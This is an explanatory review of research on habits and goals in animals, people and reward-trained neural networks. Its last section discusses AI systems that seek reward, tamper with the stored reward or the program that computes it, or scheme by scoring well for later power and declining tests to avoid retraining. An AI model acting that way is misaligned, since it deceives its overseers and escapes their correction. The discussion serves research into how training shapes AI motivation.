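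There are also doubts about the signal. Daw told The Transmitter, in *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, that the case would be more conclusive if the signal dipped when a mouse withheld an expected action, as reward signals do when an expected reward fails to come. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who helped to lead the study, replied that holding back a movement often involves tensing muscles, which might itself produce a positive signal. The tail of the striatum also responds to threats, and nobody yet knows how the two functions are related. The team excluded eight mice because their recordings showed a response to reward, which suggested that the optical fibres had missed the tail, and checked the fibres' position in six of them. Excluding mice on this basis slightly weakens the finding that the region does not respond to reward.

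### Dopamine errors about neutral cues

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) returned to Tolman's question of whether animals learn when there is nothing to gain. They recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum of fourteen hungry rats. The rats first received pairs of neutral cues without food, with B always following A and D always following C. Then B came with food and D did not. Finally, the experimenters presented all four cues without food and measured how long the rats spent at the food port. A rat that had learned the pairs could infer that A leads to B, and B to food.

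At first, dopamine rose in response to every cue. The responses faded with repetition, as they would if they signalled novelty, but they faded faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they could not. In another five rats, Costa and colleagues reversed the order within each pair after training. The response to B and D returned at once, although these cues were no newer than before. In six more rats, they exchanged the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, more slowly, which shows that the rats expected a particular cue. When the researchers introduced food in the main group, dopamine in the same places also behaved like an ordinary reward prediction error.

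Model-free learning about reward doesn't predict these errors, because none of the cues had any value when the rats learned the pairs. The responses to A and C shrank with training. Costa and colleagues argue that they should have grown, as the response to B did once B was paired with food, if the rats valued sounds in themselves or had come to expect food after sounds while learning to use the food port. Earlier work had shown that stimulating or suppressing dopamine neurons changes learning about pairs of neutral cues, so the dopamine signal probably contributes to this learning.

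A planner needs to know that one cue follows another, though knowing this doesn't amount to having a goal. The final test shows that rats can use such knowledge. Six control rats spent more time at the food port during A than during C, although neither cue had ever come with food. In eight other rats, the experimenters used a drug to suppress the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, during this test only. These rats still distinguished B from D, but not A from C. If A had acquired a stored value while B was being paired with food, the drugged rats should have been able to use that value, as they did with B. The control rats therefore probably worked out the value of A when they encountered it in the test, which a simple chain of past reinforcement can't explain. Costa and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the response to A falls when the food loses its value.

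The dopamine recordings from the final test fit this interpretation less well. Suppressing the orbitofrontal cortex reduced the dopamine response to A in the accumbens and left the other responses largely unchanged, as Costa and colleagues had predicted. But in the control rats, dopamine rose about as much for C as for A, while an earlier study of individual dopamine neurons had found a stronger response to A. Dopamine release doesn't always follow the firing of the neurons, and six animals may be too few to reveal a small difference. Whatever the reason, the overall level of dopamine in these places can't be why the control rats looked for food during A and not during C.

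## Experiments on human habits

In Adams's experiments, rats that had earned 500 pellets by pressing a lever kept pressing it even when they would no longer eat the pellets. Researchers have found it difficult to show that repetition also turns people's goal-directed actions into habits, even though most adults have repeated some actions, such as locking their front door, far more than 500 times. Psychologists disagree about whether people really stay goal-directed or the tests fail to detect their habits.

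After moderate training, people respond to devaluation much as rats do. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which Valentin and colleagues taught people two actions that earned two different foods, then let them eat one of the foods until they wanted no more. In a test without food, people took the action for that food less often. Researchers disagree about what happens after longer training.

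### One day of training or three

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, trained 32 people who had not eaten for at least six hours. Each person lay in a brain scanner and saw abstract patterns on a screen. One pattern meant that pressing a certain key could earn M&Ms, another meant that a different key could earn corn chips, and a third meant rest. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, and the next press earned it. One group practised for two eight-minute sessions on a single day, the other for four sessions a day on three days.

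Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten. The three-day group kept pressing for both foods, although their liking for the eaten food had fallen about as much as the one-day group's. Over the three days, an area of the right putamen responded more and more strongly to the patterns. The putamen is part of the striatum, and Tricomi and colleagues think this area corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum, which habits depend on in rats.

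The analysis included only 31 people, so a few unusual participants could have produced the difference. The result was surprising because training with two actions and two foods often keeps rats goal-directed.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments, the last two of which were close copies of the original study. None of the five showed that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation.

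| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | experimenter disconnects one electrode |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | experimenter removes one earpiece |
| Press a key for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | instructions say some coins now cost points |
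| Press keys for two foods, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days (on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses) | person eats one food until full |
| Press keys for two foods, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days (on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses) | person eats one food until full |

In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by an average of 74 per cent on the side where the electrode no longer worked, and by 2 per cent on the other side. The noise experiment gave a hint of habit after 48 trials, but people who had 96 trials were as sensitive to devaluation as people who had four. In each food experiment, the data favoured by nearly four to one a model in which training had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation. People kept pressing to some extent for food they no longer wanted, as they would out of habit, but no more after three days of practice than after one.

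The replications were not exact, because De Wit and colleagues told people every day that they needn't keep pressing for food they didn't want, while Tricomi and colleagues told them only on the first day. In the original study, the one-day group therefore heard this instruction shortly before the test, and the three-day group heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference is minor. But if it explains why the original groups behaved differently, their behaviour reflected how well they remembered the instruction rather than how strong their habits were.

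Another difference was that the original study used a scanner, whose noise might have made it harder for people to keep a goal in mind. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study outside a scanner with 306 people in four laboratories, and found no effect of training length at any site. *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain* (Gera, Bar Or and colleagues, 2023) then tested 123 people in a scanner, about four times as many as in the original study, and also found no effect of training length. The lack of a scanner therefore can't explain the earlier failures.

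### Does one day already create a habit?

These failures might seem to show that people stay goal-directed however much they practise. But Pool and colleagues suggest that most of their participants already had a habit after one day, which left little for two more days of training to change. They scored each person as follows:

index = change in pressing for the valued food − change in pressing for the devalued food

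Suppose a woman presses three times a second for each food during training. If, after devaluation, she keeps that rate for the valued food but slows to once a second for the devalued one, her index is 0 − (−2) = 2. If neither rate changes, her index is 0, as expected if she is pressing out of habit.

A statistical model that groups people by similar scores placed 212 of the 306 people in a group with scores near zero. This group included 68 per cent of the people with one day of training and 71 per cent of those with three days. The average effect of devaluation came from a minority who adjusted strongly. Gera and colleagues also found that most people in both their training groups hardly adjusted.

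Pool and colleagues also looked at questionnaires from 199 of their participants. Longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation among people with little anxiety and worry, while more anxious people were already insensitive after one day. This analysis was exploratory, and Gera and colleagues saw only a weak trend in the same direction.

A rival explanation is that many of the people who kept pressing still wanted the food. They did not have to eat it immediately and could look forward to having it later. Smokers who have just smoked their fill also keep responding for cigarettes, because they know they will want one again. Someone who is full but presses a key to earn a snack for the journey home is acting for a goal, yet her index would be close to zero.

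### Replacing food with money

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested this explanation by using a reward that nobody would want to save for later. Students at the University of Málaga pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, worth equal amounts of money. After training, a message announced a crisis, and from then on one of the two rewards would reduce their earnings. The students then did a test in which neither reward appeared. The researchers excluded 16 of the 123 students who finished because they had not learned which pattern went with which reward. Of the 107 who remained, 55 had trained for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days.

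Both groups pressed far less for the reward that now cost them money, and the size of the drop did not depend reliably on training. This result alone is weak evidence that training has no effect on the drop, since the data favoured a model without that effect by only 1.6 to 1.

The same kind of model split the students into two clusters based on their individual scores, with 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less, although Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted a single goal-directed cluster. The less sensitive cluster made up 34 per cent of the sample, compared with 69 per cent in the study by Pool and colleagues, and its members adjusted about as much, on average, as the sensitive people in the earlier studies. Anxiety and stress didn't predict who adjusted less.

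Some of the 36 were clearly not acting from habit, because they never pressed for the devalued reward during the test. The index misclassified them because they pressed slowly throughout. If someone presses once every five seconds for each reward and then stops pressing for one of them, her index is only 0.2.

Students who trained longer were also more likely to be sensitive to devaluation. The sensitive cluster included 77 per cent of those who trained for three days and 56 per cent of those who trained for one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people with more practice were less confused by the announcement. If repetition were strengthening a habit, we would expect longer training to make students less sensitive.

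If one day of this task creates strong habits in most people, using money instead of food shouldn't have eliminated most of them. But the comparison between studies is imperfect, because Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not run a group that earned food and ate until full, and a warning about losing money may make people think about consequences more than a full stomach does. They reply that the experiments that have shown human habits also used instructions to change the task.

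Their reanalysis of the earlier food experiments avoids the problem of comparing different rewards. In the data from Pool and colleagues, people whose liking for the eaten food fell more, relative to the other food, also tended to adjust their pressing more (rank correlation 0.20). In the data from Gera and colleagues, the correlation was 0.28, and people in the less sensitive cluster still liked the eaten food more than the others did. Devaluation had not worked equally well on everyone, although the large average fall in liking had seemed to prove that it worked.

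The correlations are too weak to show that everyone who kept pressing still wanted the food. A rank correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in people's ranks, and one of 0.20 for 4 per cent. Single ratings of pleasantness are imprecise, which would weaken any real correlation, but some people may have pressed out of boredom and others out of habit. Even so, there is little evidence that one day of training created habits in most people. That claim depends on taking a failure to respond to devaluation as proof of habit, an inference that Turner and Balleine criticised in rats. The reanalysis also shows that the devaluation itself had failed for some people.

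*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that breaking the link between the action and the reward also failed to reveal habits in this kind of task after three days of training.

### Training in everyday life

Three days in a laboratory may be too short a time to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a study of everyday routines in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. In laboratory sessions, people also repeat an action many times in a row, with nothing else to do.

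Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the training onto people's own phones. In their game, players could land a spaceship on a planet at any time of day and dig for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit took about ten seconds and cost a little gold, and about one in three yielded gold. On the third day for one group, and the tenth day for two others, players got a message that their warehouse was full until the next day, so visiting again that day would only cost them gold.

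According to their statistical model, the message reduced visits by about 88 per cent after short training, and by 77 and 72 per cent in the two groups with long training. This smaller reduction after long training is the effect that the laboratory studies had failed to find. All the groups seemed to understand the message, because they collected less gold in a short side game once the warehouse was full, and this reduction did not differ reliably between the groups.

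The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers had to replace their planned statistical model because it fitted the data badly. Individual scores for sensitivity to devaluation averaged almost the same after short training (0.47) and long training (0.45). People with long training were also no less likely to stop visiting altogether. Players had to visit at least five times a day to stay in the study, so some may have made extra visits to be safe, which would be another case of goal-directed behaviour that looks like a habit.

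### When people must answer fast

People may form habits in the laboratory but suppress them during the test. In the food and money experiments, they pressed at their own pace, so they had time to notice an unwanted urge and stop. In the forced-response method, the experimenter limits that time by fixing when a person must respond and varying how long beforehand the cue appears.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, published in 2019, in which people learned a different response to each of four cues. Some practised in a single session and others over four days. The researchers then changed the correct responses to two of the cues. When people had little time to prepare, those with four days of practice were more likely to make the old response. When they had more time, the amount of practice made no difference.

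*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar pattern in people who had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Long practice biased them towards the more familiar set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias had mostly gone by two and a half to three seconds. If long practice had only made people tired or less able to control themselves, they should have shown the bias when they responded more slowly too.

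This time course fits the model by Zhang and colleagues, in which a strong habit gives a response a head start and the person needs time to override it in line with their goals. It also explains why devaluation tests without time limits would fail to detect human habits. A person can make the old response when hurried and the correct one when given more time, so a habit can exist in someone whose unhurried behaviour is fully goal-directed.

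Time pressure does not always reveal a habit, however. At the end of their Amsterdam experiment, de Wit and colleagues showed each pattern for only 0.8 seconds and told people to respond only for the food they preferred. People pressed about 22 out of 27 times for that food and fewer than three out of 27 times for the other, however long they had trained. They only had to hold back a response, while Hardwick's participants had to replace one response with another. Du and Haith found in 2025 that selecting a response becomes habitual more readily than starting one, which may explain the difference.

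Hardwick and colleagues' forced-response experiment changed which response was correct, but people still wanted to be correct, so it too tested something other than devaluation. Their mistakes show that practice can make a cue trigger a response that conflicts with a person's goal, but not what would happen if the goal itself lost its value. Luque and colleagues came closer to testing that. Under time pressure, people took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value than when it had not, and this delay grew with training. The delay suggests that the old response was competing with the new one even when people answered correctly.

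### The two-step task

Some researchers have tried to avoid long training by looking for signs of stored values in ordinary choices. The best-known method is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and four colleagues introduced in 2011. A person first chooses between symbols A and B. A leads to one pair of further symbols (pair 1) on 70 per cent of trials and to another (pair 2) on the other 30 per cent. B has the reverse probabilities. The person then picks a symbol from the pair that appears and may win money. The chance of winning with each of these second symbols changes slowly, so there is always something to learn.

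Suppose someone chooses A, reaches pair 2 by the less likely route, and wins. A learner that relies on stored values credits the first choice with the win and becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner raises its estimate of pair 2 and becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads there. If the best symbol in pair 1 is now worth 0.4 and the best in pair 2 is worth 0.6, the planner values A at 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and B at 0.54. Both learners would repeat their choice after a win by the more likely route, so it takes the less likely route to distinguish them.

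People's choices seemed to combine both patterns. Daw and colleagues described them with a mixture:

Q(a) = w Q_plan(a) + (1 − w) Q_stored(a)

Here Q(a) is the value that guides the choice of action a. The weight w is 1 for someone who only plans and 0 for someone who relies only on stored values. The fitted weights typically lay between these extremes, which many researchers took as evidence that planning and habit operate side by side.

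Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged this interpretation in 2020. They showed by simulation that an agent can plan on every trial and still look like a mixture if it misunderstands the task. Someone who wrongly believes that symbol A is lucky has a reason to choose it again after any win, even a win by the unlikely route. Researchers who assume that this person understands the task will attribute the choice to a stored value. Feher da Silva and Hare also found that many people did misunderstand the task. When they explained it in more detail, people mostly chose as a planner would, with little or no sign of simple stored values. A fitted weight between 0 and 1 therefore doesn't prove that a person has two systems.

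Even if the task does measure stored values, they may not be habits. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), Gillan, Otto and colleagues compared people's choices in the two-step task with their response to devaluation. People who planned more were more sensitive to devaluation, but the stored-value part of people's choices did not predict how much they persisted with the devalued action. De Wit and colleagues report that another study found the same. This fits Miller and colleagues' argument that a habit need not involve any estimate of reward. We would also expect this result if the stored-value score mostly reflects confusion about the task.

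### What diaries record

Habits appear to be common outside the laboratory. In diary studies that Wendy Wood and two colleagues published in 2002, students recorded once an hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. About 43 per cent of their actions counted as habitual because the students did them almost every day and usually in the same setting. They were often thinking about something else during these actions.

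Wood's definition of a habit is based on how often an action occurs and how stable its setting is, while a devaluation test measures whether the action continues once its outcome becomes worthless. The figure of 43 per cent therefore does not mean that people carry out that share of their actions regardless of the results. A man who makes coffee in the same kitchen every morning while thinking about work has a habit by the diary measure. If he stops on the first morning after his doctor tells him to avoid coffee, before he could learn from any new experience, the same routine was goal-directed by the devaluation test. People can do something for a goal without having to think about it.

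The two kinds of measure can also give different results for the same people. In the Amsterdam experiment, the three-day group agreed more strongly than the one-day group that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. But the two groups were equally sensitive to devaluation, so the extra practice had made the action feel more automatic without making it less dependent on the food's value.

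A field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe comes closer to combining the two measures. Researchers gave people stale popcorn in either a cinema or a meeting room. People who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it in the cinema, but not in the meeting room. The familiar setting seems to have triggered eating even though the popcorn was stale, and people kept eating after they had tasted it. People who like popcorn may still value it when it is stale, but that alone can't easily explain the difference between the two rooms.

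## Networks trained by reward: arguments and experiments

Engineers who train an artificial neural network by reward know the exact rule that changes it, and they can read or alter any number inside it afterwards. Nobody can do that with a rat or a person, so in these networks researchers can examine more directly whether reinforcement produces a represented end or only responses that were rewarded in the past.

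### What a reward does to a network

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In policy-gradient learning, a family of model-free methods, the network outputs a probability for each action, and rewards change the weights so as to make earlier actions more or less likely. The basic update after an action a in situation s is

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the learning rate, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gave to the action. The gradient, ∇, is the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. G is the "return", which, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains, adds up the rewards from the time t of the action onwards and discounts the later ones:

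Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a simulated mouse has a single weight θ and turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 it turns left half the time. On its first run it turns left and finds cheese, which gives a return G of 1. The gradient is 1 minus the probability of turning left, or 0.5, so with α = 1 the weight rises to 0.5. The mouse now turns left 62 per cent of the time. A second rewarded left turn adds 0.38 to the weight and raises the probability to 71 per cent. When the mouse turns right and finds nothing, G is 0 and the weight stays the same.

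Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier, and the mouse never receives it as an input. Training leaves only a weight of 0.88, which, like the bond in Thorndike's law of effect, contains no record of what the reward was. If an engineer stops the updates and removes the cheese, the mouse will still turn left 71 per cent of the time, as it would from habit.

A larger network could turn left because it predicted cheese there, and the update would then strengthen the influence of that prediction. The equation applies whether or not the network makes such predictions. It shows that a network trained by reward need not represent reward, but leaves open whether the network represents some other end.

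Practical versions usually subtract from G an estimate of the expected return, so that a return below the estimate makes an action less likely. Engineers call the part of the system that makes this estimate the critic, and the part that chooses actions the actor.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that many people concerned with AI safety misunderstood what reward does. They expected a very capable system trained by reward to want reward, and perhaps to seize control of whatever produced it. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing it without the reward.

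Suppose a robot is learning to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button whenever the robot succeeds, and each press strengthens the computations that led to success, such as a rule for reaching towards rubbish in the middle of the camera's view. Turner sees no reason why the robot would press the button itself, even if it later worked out that the button causes these changes. Its training strengthened computations about rubbish, and those computations will determine what it does. A robot that cared about clearing rubbish would even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about something else.

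Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement-learning methods eventually find the policy with the most reward, which might well be to press the reward button. Turner replies that these proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, everyone would travel to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug just because it existed.

He also denies that selecting for reward means selecting for a desire for reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, training selects for putting rubbish in the bin just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things.

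This argument is about reward and doesn't count against other ends. Turner's robot might represent a clean room and plan how to get one, so a teleological account of its behaviour could be right. Turner also limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods. He conceded that most people, unless really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, which he doubts, people sometimes meet his definition of a reward optimiser.

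### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, developed these ideas into shard theory. A shard is a learned motivation that influences behaviour only in some situations. An interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) opened with the question of whether superhuman AI would be a ruthlessly coherent optimiser or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

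In LawrenceC's summary of the theory, shards influence behaviour by making bids to a planner. A baby's juice shard might bring a memory of juice to mind when a pouch is nearby. When such memories lead the planner to choose plans that end in juice, reinforcement strengthens the shard's tendency to bring them up. The shard does not plan, so it has no particular tendency to prompt the planner in ways that have never worked before.

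This combines the two accounts. The planner predicts outcomes, as a teleological account requires, but present stimuli and past reinforcement determine which outcomes it attends to. One reader of LawrenceC's summary objected that a more goal-directed part of the system would surely take control and make the shards obsolete. Another replied that the planner consists of shards and so does not compete with them, since learned, context-dependent tendencies also shape how the system plans and evaluates. This answers the objection that something outside the shards would replace them, but some shards might still strengthen while others weakened, until one aim dominated.

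### Selection, planning and inborn drives

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Turner that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore come to favour the pursuit of reward. For example, if people grade an AI's answers, it can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer they will like most than by working out which is best. LawrenceC added that as training covers more tasks, fewer features of the world match the reward perfectly and could substitute for it.

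Selection could also favour a policy that acts as a reward maximiser without having any concept of reward. The computer that trains the rubbish robot stores the reward as a number in its memory. One policy might aim to get rubbish into the bin, another to make that stored number large, and a third to change the program that calculates it. All three aim at facts about the world, so none of them needs a concept of reward. A thorough enough search for high reward would favour the policies that tamper with the memory or the program, because they would score highest.

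Turner answered, in the discussion of LawrenceC's summary, that training can only strengthen what an agent actually does. If AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, could earn a million points from a glitch by performing 300 precise actions in a row, a policy that used the glitch would score best. But the program would almost never stumble on it, so no update would favour it. An agent that understood its own training could also avoid exploring, as a person can refuse cocaine because she knows it is addictive. The strength of the selection argument therefore depends on how widely a system explores and how long it trains.

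Planning algorithms are a clearer exception. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, searches through possible moves and mostly picks those it estimates will lead to a win. Since it is rewarded for winning, it chooses moves by expected reward. Turner's restriction to model-free methods excludes such programs, but it limits only how a network learns and leaves open what it learns.

For example, suppose a network with a memory receives its recent rewards as inputs and learns, by the same policy-gradient rule, in mazes where the cheese sometimes switches sides. After training, with its weights frozen, it might turn left until it has found nothing five times in a row and then start turning right. The one-weight mouse would keep turning left until further training changed it. Although the choices of the network with a memory depend on reward as it arrives, the network may not have reward as a goal,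 because a simple rule of changing sides after five failures in a row would produce the same choices.

Turner compares AI with people, pointing out that reward shapes the brain, yet people don't mainly want reward. Christiano considers this weak evidence about AI, because the brain does much besides searching for behaviour that brings reward. He doubts, for instance, that reinforcement alone explains why people fear death or want their children to succeed.

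The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases his view of human motivation on neuroscience. He holds in *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback* that some drives are innate, such as those that make pain bad and eating good when one is hungry. In his replies to Turner's essay and LawrenceC's summary, he describes inborn circuits that do more than reinforce. One in the brainstem regulates the heartbeat, because a baby that had to learn to do this wouldn't survive. Another contributes to disgust. People learn to find many things disgusting, but the learned part interacts with a brainstem system that receives tastes and smells directly, so some disgust needs no learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly describes a "steering subsystem" that runs reflexes from birth and sends the learning parts of the brain a wider variety of training signals than the reward functions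 used in AI provide.

Byrnes accepts much of shard theory and more or less accepts its claim that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions are inborn. But those reactions weaken the comparison between animals and machines. Hunger changes a rat's behaviour immediately, and Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats approached the salt lever before any new reward could have reinforced doing so. In the policy-gradient update, reward changes the network's weights and so affects only later behaviour. A network has nothing like hunger unless its designers build it in or training happens to create it.

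Turner no longer endorses one of his earlier arguments, that reward could become a system's main aim only if thoughts about reward took hold early in training, when the system didn't yet know about reward. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. His reason for dropping the argument is that language models learn what reward is from the text they are trained on before reinforcement begins, so reinforcement could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. That text also contains many stories of reward-seeking AI systems, which a model might imitate.

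He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will pursue reward for its own sake, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a system spontaneously. He distinguishes pursuing reward from language models' tendency to exploit loopholes in their tasks, which doesn't require them to pursue the reward signal.

### Different motivations, same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) puts these competing predictions into one framework. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the AI's actions, perhaps only in some contexts. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training rewards. To predict which patterns will survive, a researcher draws a causal diagram from the AI's actions, through reward, to a pattern's influence on the finished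 system. The researcher then assesses how much the behaviour produced by each possible motivation would help preserve that motivation.

Suppose an AI learns to write programs, and its reward is the number of automatic tests its code passes plus a score from another network that judges the code. Mallen identifies several kinds of motivation that could produce the best possible score. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection. The best-known kind is the reward seeker. Another kind, the influence seeker, wants to keep its influence on the system the developers release, even if it gets less reward. A schemer wants something it could achieve after its release, such as long-term power, and scores well in order to get it. The AI might also have a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests when there are tests and getting a high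 score from the judge when there is a judge.

All of these could produce the same behaviour in training, so that behaviour can't show which one the AI has. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is a reward seeker. If every alternative predicts the same training behaviour, her estimate should still be 20 per cent after she watches a million training runs.

An "honest test" could distinguish between some of them. In this test, the developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, and the AI knows that accepting may lead them to retrain it.

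| Motivation | Aim | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | reward in the current episode | takes the reward |
| Influence seeker | influence on the released system | declines, to avoid retraining |
| Schemer | a later end, such as long-term power | declines, if release would serve that end |
| Mixture of narrow motivations | whatever paid in each kind of situation | depends on which motivation the test triggers |

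If a reward seeker would accept the offer 90 per cent of the time and the alternatives 10 per cent of the time on average, an acceptance would raise the researcher's probability that the AI is a reward seeker from 20 to 69 per cent. But an AI that didn't believe the offer might decline it whatever its motivation. Training the AI to decline might only teach it not to believe such offers.

When behaviour doesn't settle the question, Mallen turns to other considerations, which support different answers. One general aim may take less of the network to represent than many narrow ones. It also helps in unfamiliar tasks for which the AI has no tailored motivation, so training on varied tasks should strengthen it more. But narrow rules are faster to apply, and a handful may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. Far more possible long-term aims would lead to scheming than there are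 kinds of fitness-seeking, but a schemer has to do extra reasoning about why reward is useful to it, and training might gradually remove that reasoning. Because real training is never perfect, motivations that score less than the maximum can also survive. Mallen doesn't assign numbers to any of these considerations, so the model doesn't resolve the disagreement between them.

Even reward seekers could want different things. Redwood Research distinguishes an AI that wants the total reward in an episode from one that wants the return on its present action. The two behave identically if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. But if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the choice is between a reward of 8 now and 10 three steps later, the first AI would wait for the higher total, while the second would take the 8 because the later reward is worth only 7.3 after discounting.

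Mallen uses "motivation" broadly enough to include an aim such as having a closing bracket after an opening bracket, and makes no claim about what the AI represents internally. Mallen acknowledges that any behaviour fits some collection of such motivations, much as any policy maximises some utility function. To find out whether a trained network represents an end, researchers have to change its situation or look inside it.

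### The agent that ran past the coin

Early experiments of this kind used small networks that learned video games from scratch. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only in training.

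*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was looking for the coin.

To find out what the agent was pursuing instead, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and these estimates didn't noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it hard to assign one goal to the whole system. The end of the level wasn't the actor's goal either, since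 the actor ran straight past it. A learned tendency to run right, combined with skilled responses to obstacles, explains the actor's behaviour without assuming that it represented an end.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' test for agents and devices. They applied the test to simulated paths through a small grid. It gave a probability above 0.999 that a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location was an agent, and a probability of 0.07 for one that had memorised a single path and got lost elsewhere. This supports their distinction between pursuing the wrong thing and simply failing. But a policy can count as an agent in this test without representing a goal, and they say their work does not show that a network has learned to optimise internally.

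A slightly more complicated mouse can learn to rely on the wrong cue. It has a weight u for turning left regardless of where the cheese is, and a weight v for turning towards the cheese. It turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = u + 0.5v when the cheese is on the left and u − 0.5v when it is on the right. The factor of 0.5 makes the cheese a fainter cue. If both weights start at 0 and the cheese is always on the left, each rewarded turn raises u by twice as much as v. By the time u is 4 and v is 2, the mouse turns left 99 per cent of the time. When the cheese moves to the right, z falls only from 5 to 3, and the mouse still turns left, away from the cheese, 95 per cent of the time, even though its training rewarded only finding cheese.

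If some of the training mazes have cheese on the right, each success there lowers u and raises v. Langosco and colleagues saw a similar effect in CoinRun, where the agent went for the coin much more reliably if it was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within the top right corner of a maze game, the agent kept relying on location until the region the cheese could appear in was quite large.

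In another of their games, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It learned in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There it usually went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of the keys it already had. This resembles a drive to collect keys, but one without a set point, since having enough keys didn't reduce it.

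### The pull towards cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, supervised by Turner) examines the internals of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network had 3.5 million weights and had learned in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

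The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, making over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to get there. An agent that simply wanted cheese and weighed up the effort would respond to the number of steps, not the straight-line distance. This network seems to have had at least two context-dependent motivations, and seeing cheese nearby strengthened one of them.

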